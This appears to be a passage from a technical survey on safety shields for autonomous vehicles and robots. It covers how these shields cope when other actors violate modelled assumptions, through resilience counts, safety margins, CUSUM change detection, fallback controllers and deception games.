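| 6 m/s² | collision after 3.2 s at 3.2 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | collision after 1.8 s at 5.5 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | collision after 1.4 s at 7.1 m/s |

The theorem covers only the first row, but the 5 metres protect the follower up to a braking rate of about 5.7 metres per second squared. Above that rate, the impact speed rises gradually. This assumes the follower keeps braking, but a finite shield that treats the leader's braking as a win may let the agent accelerate instead. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared almost from the start, the cars collide after about one second at an impact speed of 10 metres per second. The impact energy is then more than three times that with full braking.

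Braking can also prevent the crash. Suppose the leader brakes at 8 for only one second and then holds its speed. After about half a second the follower is outside the winning region, so the leader could force a collision even without braking harder than 5. But the leader stops braking, and if the follower keeps braking, the gap never falls below 2.6 metres. If the follower had accelerated instead, the cars would have collided just as the leader released its brakes.

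### Resuming the game after a violation

The simplest repair is to restart the game from the state the agent observes. If that state is in the winning region and the others behave as modelled from then on, the original theorem applies again with a new starting state. In the tank, 53 litres is in the winning region, so the shield can keep applying its usual limits. This repair does not make the shield more restrictive, because the shield acts as before until the violation.

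*DCSYNTH* (2017), on synthesizing controllers and shields, distinguishes two requirements. "Be-Correct" requires the guarantee only if the assumptions have held without interruption, while "Be-Currently-Correct" requires it whenever they hold now. Restarting comes close to meeting the second, but it cannot help if the violation has already moved the agent out of the winning region.

Outside that region, the agent should still try to stay safe, a goal that Bloem and colleagues call "Never Give Up". They describe a method by Faella that plays the winning strategy wherever one exists and elsewhere plays a strategy that would win if the environment cooperated. A least-restrictive filter based on a safety value function V needs no such addition, because V also has values below zero and the filter keeps choosing actions to raise it after a breach.

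Some methods accept violations of the guarantee but limit them in proportion to the violations of the assumptions. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool whose controllers break their safety guarantees only finitely often if the environment breaks its safety assumptions only finitely often. This is useful for a system that may answer one request late and then return to normal, but of little use for preventing collisions, because the first violation is already a crash.

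### Tolerating a set number of violations

A shield can prevent even the first crash if it has a safety margin. The tank shield has none, because it lets the valve open at up to 93 litres, and one extra litre during the next three seconds could then make the tank overflow. Lowering the limit to 92 allows for one extra litre each time the valve opens, and a limit of 91 allows for two. A limit of 90 allows for three, which is the same as assuming that the pipe always delivers up to 3 litres per second. Each extra litre tolerated shrinks the range in which the agent may choose freely by one litre.

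After the valve closes, the level cannot rise, so the reserve is available again at the next opening. Ehlers and Topcu designed a method for this kind of guarantee. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the controller meets its guarantees as long as at most k violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. If tolerating violations of one assumption makes it harder to tolerate violations of another, the method lists the best available combinations, from which the designer can choose.

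Counting tolerable violations can also expose a faulty specification. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) considers a delivery robot that should always move as it requests on a grid with an obstacle. An automated analysis found that the robot could tolerate five violations, more than expected. After another guarantee was added, the number fell to one, which makes sense because the goal region is one cell away from the obstacle.

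*Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) counts violations of the model over the whole run. It adds "disturbance edges" to the safety game, which are extra transitions that may occasionally override the agent's move, and it assumes nothing about how often they do so. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extends the method to other kinds of game and defines the resilience of a state as the number of disturbances it takes to defeat the agent's best strategy.

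An algorithm computes the resilience of each state as follows:

1. States outside the winning region get resilience 0.
2. A state from which a disturbance can lead to a state of resilience r gets at most r + 1.
3. A state from which the opponent can force the game into a state of resilience r without a disturbance gets at most r.
4. The algorithm alternates steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. States that still have no number can withstand any number of disturbances in a safety game.

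Suppose a robot and a person are in a long corridor with free space behind the robot. In each round the robot can retreat one cell and the person can follow by one cell, so the robot can always keep its distance. A disturbance is a lunge that shortens the gap by two cells whatever the robot does. With a gap of 1 or 2 cells, one lunge causes a collision, so the resilience is 1. With a gap of 3 or 4 cells the resilience is 2, and with 5 or 6 it is 3.

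The safety proof uses these numbers. Between disturbances, the agent can keep the resilience from falling, and each disturbance lowers it by at most one. If there are fewer disturbances than the resilience of the starting state, the agent is still in the winning region at the end. To withstand more disturbances, the shield must keep the robot farther away, at least 3 cells for one lunge and 5 for two.

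After a lunge, the person can keep following, so this robot may never regain the lost cells, and its reserve has to last the whole run. If it could retreat two cells per round, it would gain one cell in each normal round and could withstand another lunge after two such rounds. That is the kind of guarantee Ehlers and Topcu aim for.

Neider and colleagues report that computing the resilience of every state adds only polynomial overhead to solving the original game. But their model leaves out only how often disturbances occur, and the designer still has to list where each one can lead. A lunge of three cells is outside this model too. Neider and colleagues treat disturbances as rare events rather than hostile acts. The guarantee holds for the worst possible timing, but an attacker can lunge more often than the shield allows for.

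### Margins in the safety value function

In continuous time, the designer can keep a reserve by making the filter intervene while the safety value is still above zero. For the robot retreating from a person, a 1-metre reserve is used up in two seconds if she walks at 1.5 metres per second instead of the assumed 0.5.

The same reserve can cover violations of different sizes. So and colleagues point out that a safety value based on distance measures clearance rather than tolerance to disturbances. In the two-car example, a gap of 5 metres at equal speeds gives a safety value of 5 at any speed. At 10 metres per second, the follower could avoid a collision if the leader braked at up to 10 metres per second squared. That limit falls to 5.7 metres per second squared at 20 metres per second, and to 5.3 at 30. A single threshold for all speeds therefore protects slow cars much more than fast ones.

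A filter that limits how fast V may fall can give a more precise guarantee. Let x be the robot's spare distance, and suppose the filter lets x shrink by at most x metres per second if the person walks at no more than 0.5. If she actually walks at 0.8, x settles at −0.3, where the filter makes the robot retreat as fast as she approaches. The robot is then 30 centimetres inside its required clearance but gets no closer, so increasing the clearance by 30 centimetres would cover the error. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* develops barrier functions for this kind of guarantee, which holds only while the robot can move fast enough to compensate. At 1.5 metres per second the person is faster than the robot, and no fixed margin is enough indefinitely.

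*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) calculates how much error an existing controller tolerates if it was computed on cells. For each cell and action, the margin is the furthest the possible next states can shift while all staying inside a chosen set of cells, which for a safety game is the winning region. If the tank's valve is open and free to move at 80 litres, keeping it open leads to at most 82 litres, which leaves a margin of 17 litres. At 97 litres, keeping it open can lead to 99, so the margin is zero.

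Ait Si and colleagues prove that the controller remains correct, with no new computation, if the real system deviates from its model by less than these margins. An earlier method gave smaller margins because it required the whole abstraction to remain valid. The analysis leaves the controller unchanged and therefore just as permissive, but it gives little or no protection to actions at the edge of the winning region. A designer who wants a minimum margin everywhere has to block those actions.

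### Spending a disturbance budget

The effort budget of So and colleagues also works as a reserve, which one version of their filter releases gradually as the opponent uses effort. Let D be the budget and A the effort used so far. The filter keeps J(x), the effort the opponent still needs to cause a failure, at or above D − A. For the robot with J = 3x and a budget of 3 metres of walking, the gap x must be at least 1 metre at first. After the person has walked 1.5 metres, half a metre is enough.

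This filter avoids the rapid switching of the simpler version, but it has to measure the disturbance in real time. It also lets the robot's reserve of distance shrink as the opponent attacks, because it is designed for an opponent who runs out of energy. A person who rests and then lunges again has new energy, but the robot has already given up part of its reserve. The simpler filter restores the full reserve if the robot has room to retreat.

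### Tests beyond the assumed bound

So and colleagues also tested disturbances stronger than a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) filter assumes. In simulation, a mass moving along a line had to stay on one side of a point while short, strong pushes acted on it. In the runs they show, the mass crossed the point under two HJI filters, whose assumed bounds the pushes exceeded, and under a filter that assumed no disturbance. The effort-based filter kept the mass on the safe side.

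Assuming larger bounds made the HJI filters safer in these simulations but also made them intervene more. The effort-based filter was as safe as the safest HJI filter and intervened less.

This comparison favours the effort-based filter, because the total effort of the pushes stayed within its budget. It therefore tests only the HJI filters outside their adversary model. The hardware experiment with the small drone, which behaved differently than in training, comes closer to testing the effort-based filter outside its own model, though the drone's turns may still have fitted the budget.

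### Assuming less

A designer can also make violations rarer by assuming less about the other actors. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that finds an assumption excluding as few of the opponent's moves as possible. In the six-cell corridor with an outsider, no shield existed, but it is enough to assume that the outsider never enters the other robot's cell. This assumption excludes far fewer moves than assuming the outsider never moves left, and people are much less likely to break it.

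Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, seeks assumptions that allow every cooperative behaviour of the others under which the controller can meet its specification. When the method is applied to robots that work with people, the robot asks for cooperation only when necessary. But even with a weak assumption, the agent may depend on others' cooperation when it is in most danger. The robot in the corridor, for example, may be pressed against the wall and avoid a collision only if the outsider holds back.

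*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that corrects its assumptions during operation. When the robot detects that the environment has broken an assumption, it relaxes the assumption and searches for new skills that could still let it complete its task. A warehouse robot may be able to stand still while it searches, but a car in moving traffic can't safely stop and wait.

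## Can a broken assumption be detected in time for a safe fallback?

A robot that corrects its assumptions must notice that someone has broken them while it still has room to act. How fast it can notice depends on whether the event it observes is impossible or only unlikely under its adversary model.

### Impossible and improbable events

A single observation can reveal a broken assumption if it shows an event that the model rules out. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a quantity x that changes at the rate x² + x. Starting from 2, x can only grow, so a later value below 2 contradicts the model.

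Measurement errors delay detection. Suppose a car assumes that its leader brakes at no more than 5 metres per second squared, but the leader brakes at 8. The car measures the leader's speed every 0.1 seconds with an error of up to 0.2 metres per second, so the difference between two readings can be off by 0.4. After 0.1 seconds the leader has slowed by 0.8 metres per second. The assumption allows only 0.5, but measurement error could explain the rest. In the worst case, the car needs 0.3 seconds to confirm that the assumption is broken. By then the leader has slowed by 2.4 metres per second and the readings show a drop of at least 2.0, while the assumed braking and measurement error together can account for at most 1.9.

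A probabilistic model rules out almost no behaviour. If pedestrians take one step in ten towards a robot, the robot can infer little about what a pedestrian is doing from a single such step, so it has to observe more steps.

### Fewer false alarms mean later alarms

A standard way to collect such evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each observation, the program adds ln(p₁/p₀) to a running total, where p₁ is the probability of that observation if behaviour has changed and p₀ is its probability if behaviour has not changed. The program resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

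According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), false alarms are at least e^h observations apart on average when the alarm threshold is h. A higher threshold also delays true alarms, and the delay is roughly h/D observations, where D is the average amount each observation adds to the cumulative sum after the change.

Suppose a robot observes a pedestrian's steps twice a second. Normally 10 per cent of her steps are towards the robot, but once she has decided to block its way, 60 per cent are. Each step towards the robot adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the log-likelihood ratio between blocking and normal walking, and any other step subtracts 0.81. After she decides to block the robot, the ratio rises by an average of D = 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 per step.

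| Average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Approximate delay of a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds (100 observations) | 4.6 | 3.1 s |
| 83 minutes (10,000 observations) | 9.2 | 6.1 s |
| 6 days (1,000,000 observations) | 13.8 | 9.2 s |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 1.5 seconds to the detection time. A person walking at 1.8 metres per second covers 11 metres in the 6.1 seconds shown in the middle row.

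A more sophisticated method would not shorten the delay much. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, the statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same limit to errors by language models, explains that a detector must collect ln γ units of evidence to keep false alarms γ observations apart, and that each observation supplies only D units on average.

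A person who wants to avoid detection can make D small. If she steps towards the robot 15 per cent of the time instead of 60, D falls to 0.012, and the delay in the middle row exceeds six minutes. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows how she will behave after the change and that her steps are independent.

### The margin an alarm needs

An agent can discard its own bad command before it reaches the motors, but it can detect another actor's breach only from the physical effects, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that "there is no way of reverting time". They prove that a fallback controller keeps the system safe if it takes over when the violation starts, but a monitor detects the violation only at the end of the control period. The proof also assumes that the motion follows the model again once the fallback is running, although a lead vehicle that has braked too hard may well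 keep doing so.

The designer therefore needs a second, wider adversary model for the fallback, with its own winning region W′. Let τ be the time from the breach until the fallback acts, and c the greatest speed at which the agent can approach the edge of W′ during that time. The agent is still inside W′ when the fallback takes over if its distance from the edge was at least

m = τ × c.

The earlier robot drives at 1 metre per second and must stand still before anyone reaches it. It had to begin stopping when a walker was 3.7 metres away, or when a jogger moving at 4 metres per second was 7 metres away. If the robot assumes that people walk and needs 0.3 seconds to detect a jogger, the gap between them can shrink by 1.5 metres in that time, because they approach each other at up to 5 metres per second. The robot must therefore keep 8.5 metres from everyone who might start to jog.

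For cars, c is the speed at which their stopping points approach each other, which can be much higher than the speed at which their bumpers do. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, its stopping point stays where it is. A follower that holds a speed of 20 metres per second moves its stopping point forward at 20 metres per second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds brings the two stopping points 6 metres closer, even if the follower then brakes as hard as the leader.

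The robot's 8.5 metres are more than the 7 metres required by a shield that assumes joggers from the start and needs no alarm. In general, a detector with a fully guaranteed fallback never allows a state that the wider shield would forbid, because if the agent can wait for the alarm and still win under the wider model, it was already in W′ before the breach.

Detection helps when a breach can be observed while it is still harmless. A robot that sees someone jogging 20 metres away has ample room to switch to the 7-metre distance, but if a walker 4 metres away breaks into a jog, the robot detects the change too late. A designer who relies on detection to allow shorter distances is assuming that others give warning before they become dangerous.

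### Justified Speculative Control

The cruise controller that Fulton and Platzer trained with verified monitors also has a rule for what to do after a breach. In their method, Justified Speculative Control, as long as the model monitor accepts the latest change of state, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor approves. When the model monitor rejects a change, the agent may choose any action. In one variant, the agent is then rewarded for reducing the distance between what it observes and what the model allows, so it learns to return to states the model describes.

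To break the model, Fulton and Platzer shifted the relative position of the two cars by two units with a probability of 5 per cent. After 100,000 training steps, the agent crashed from 5 of 12,848 starting states, while an agent without the monitors crashed from 10,561. It still fell behind the leader from 12,359 states. With larger probabilities, the agent crashed more often:

| Probability of a shift | Crashes with free choice after a breach | Crashes when rewarded for returning to the model |
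|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer conclude that the variant gains an advantage as disturbances grow, but differences this small could be chance. The low numbers in both columns are probably due more to the shield than to what the agent learned to do after a breach. Each shift ended immediately, so the next ordinary change of state satisfied the monitor and the shield came back on. The shield would stay off if a driver kept violating the model.

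This second phase has no proof of safety, because the safety theorem assumes an accurate model and the phase begins only when the model has failed. The agent may then accelerate towards the car in front and learn that this is bad only by trying it. Returning to the model does not ensure safety either. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second can obey the model's equations of motion and still be unable to stop in time. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that a controller is guaranteed to satisfy, those it satisfies with a stated probability, and those it is only encouraged to satisfy. A reward for returning to the model belongs to the last and weakest category.

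In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program weakens the broken assumption and computes a new shield, so the agent does not have to improvise. According to the paper, the guarantees may no longer hold when the program detects the violation, and continuing with the old shield could soon lead to a failure. The repair time adds to τ, so the agent needs a larger margin or an interim fallback.

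### Checking a learned bound in flight

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) lets a computed safety controller take over when the data contradict the model. The disturbance is an unknown force d(x) that depends only on the state. A program estimates this force from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every state. The program then uses the interval that contains d(x) with, for example, 95 per cent probability as the disturbance bound and computes the safety value V from it.

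Computing a new V can take seconds or minutes, so the program also checks the old bound against each new measurement. To keep the system safe, it is enough for the bound to be correct at one level of V between zero and the current value. For example, if V is now 3 and the bound is correct in every state where V equals 1, the safety controller can always stop V from falling below 1, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. Ideally the program would compute the probability that such a level exists, but numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points.

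In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues used a simpler check, the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. When this falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over and steers towards higher values of V. The trade-off is the same as with CUSUM. A high threshold triggers the controller after small deviations, while a low one lets the vehicle fly further into danger. The check gives a guarantee only for the current state, so the vehicle could still end up in a region where the bound is consistently wrong.

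They tested the framework on small quadrotors that had to avoid the floor and the ceiling while learning to follow a changing target height:

- In the first test, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds, the quadrotor was roughly following its target and had never crashed. The online check was off in this test.
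- In the second, the program computed a new bound from only 10 seconds of flight, and the resulting safe set was too large. The measured disturbances came close to the edge of the bound, so the safety controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A bound computed from 20 seconds of data was accurate enough for it to resume its task, with more freedom than it had at the start.
- In the third, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With it, the safety controller kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air.

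In the fan test, the first weak signs of the broken assumption came while the quadrotor still had room to climb, because the fan stood on the floor and its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The wind also stayed in one place, whereas another driver's behaviour does not depend on the car's position in a fixed way. Measurements from one encounter with a driver may therefore be little help in predicting the next.

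The quadrotor also gave up more space than necessary when it retreated from the fan. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) calls the retreat fast but "overly conservative", because the program shrank the old safe set instead of computing a new one. The paper updates the safe set during a simulated flight.

### Where to fall back to

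*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime protection requires an alarm, a backup, and a condition for switching to the backup. It also notes that a safe stop is only one possible aim of recovery.

**Braking to a stop** suits a slow robot that people can walk around, but it is much less suitable on a motorway. Suppose a car stops in its lane, and a driver approaching at 30 metres per second first sees it from 60 metres away. Even if he immediately brakes at 5 metres per second squared, he hits it at about 17 metres per second (62 kilometres per hour). An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. In an example by Mitsch and Platzer, it flies in a circle while another aircraft passes. Their model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, so the proof does not cover the circle if the alarm went off because that aircraft turned.

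A stricter shield computed in advance can take over immediately, but its guarantee holds only if the agent is already inside its winning region. At 20 metres per second with a one-second response time, a car that assumes the leader brakes at no more than 5 m/s² can follow at 29.4 metres, but a limit of 8 m/s² requires 44.4 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a car following at 29.4 metres can switch to the stricter shield, but it is already 15 metres too close.

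The designer can prevent this by making the agent always keep a fallback available. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the robot computes its ordinary plan along with a fallback plan that must end in a set of states where the robot can stay safe. The paper deals with faulty perception, and its guarantee holds only while the monitor misses no fault. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) similarly stores a verified sequence of recovery commands at each step. To protect against other actors, the designer has to check these plans against the wider adversary model, which again rules out the short following distances.

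**Handing over to a person** takes longest. Fisac and colleagues describe handovers to pilots as "notoriously prone to result in accidents". If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres before the driver has control. Handover may work when a problem develops slowly, such as a gradually failing sensor, or once another fallback has brought the car to a safe place.

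Sometimes no fallback is safe, for instance when a car is boxed into the middle lane and the car ahead brakes hard with a lorry close behind. The designer can only reduce how often this happens, for example by making the agent drive next to the hard shoulder or leave a longer gap ahead when a lorry is close behind.

### Good behaviour until the margin shrinks

An uncooperative actor can also exploit the detector by behaving well until the shield relaxes. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in the safety game. In its main example, a car does not know whether a person crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a rider can cross at up to 8 metres per second but only in one direction.

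The car keeps a probability for each type of opponent and guards against a type's moves only while that type's probability is at least a threshold, such as 20 per cent. If a dropped type becomes likely again, the car immediately resumes guarding against it. The state of the game includes these probabilities as well as the positions, so the opponent can win by misleading the car and then using the room it has gained. The car can also force the opponent to reveal its type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of the two types. The car turned left, which led the person to move as only a pedestrian would, and then passed safely on the other side.

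The guarantee requires that nobody makes a move that fits only types the car currently considers unlikely. Hu and colleagues tested this in a small version of the game that they could solve on a grid. In 1,000 trials where the assumption held, the car never crashed and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a car that always guarded against both types. When the opponent could make moves from types with a probability as low as 5 per cent, the first car crashed in 3.3 per cent of trials, while the car that guarded against both types never crashed.

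In the full version, Hu and colleagues had to learn the policies, so neither car had a guarantee. They trained an opponent to cause failures and ran it with and without the restriction:

| Car's policy | Crashes when the opponent respects the restriction | Crashes when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the most likely type | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| Ignores unlikely types, without planning for deception | 31.2% | 51.3% |
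| Deception game | 5.7% | 36.4% |
| Always guards against all types | 22.3% | 8.1% |

Planning for deception helps greatly against an opponent who must mislead the car within the rules of the game. It gives much less protection against one who does something the car has stopped expecting. Against this second kind of opponent, the most cautious car had the fewest crashes, but it still crashed or failed to finish within 10 seconds in 84 per cent of trials.

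When a driver brakes hard to cause a crash and collect insurance money, his first hard stop both breaks the car's assumption about his braking and is the attack. The car can safely make a less cautious assumption about where he will turn if it can still stop when that assumption is wrong. It cannot safely do the same for how hard he will brake, because the crash may come before the car detects the error and the fallback takes effect.
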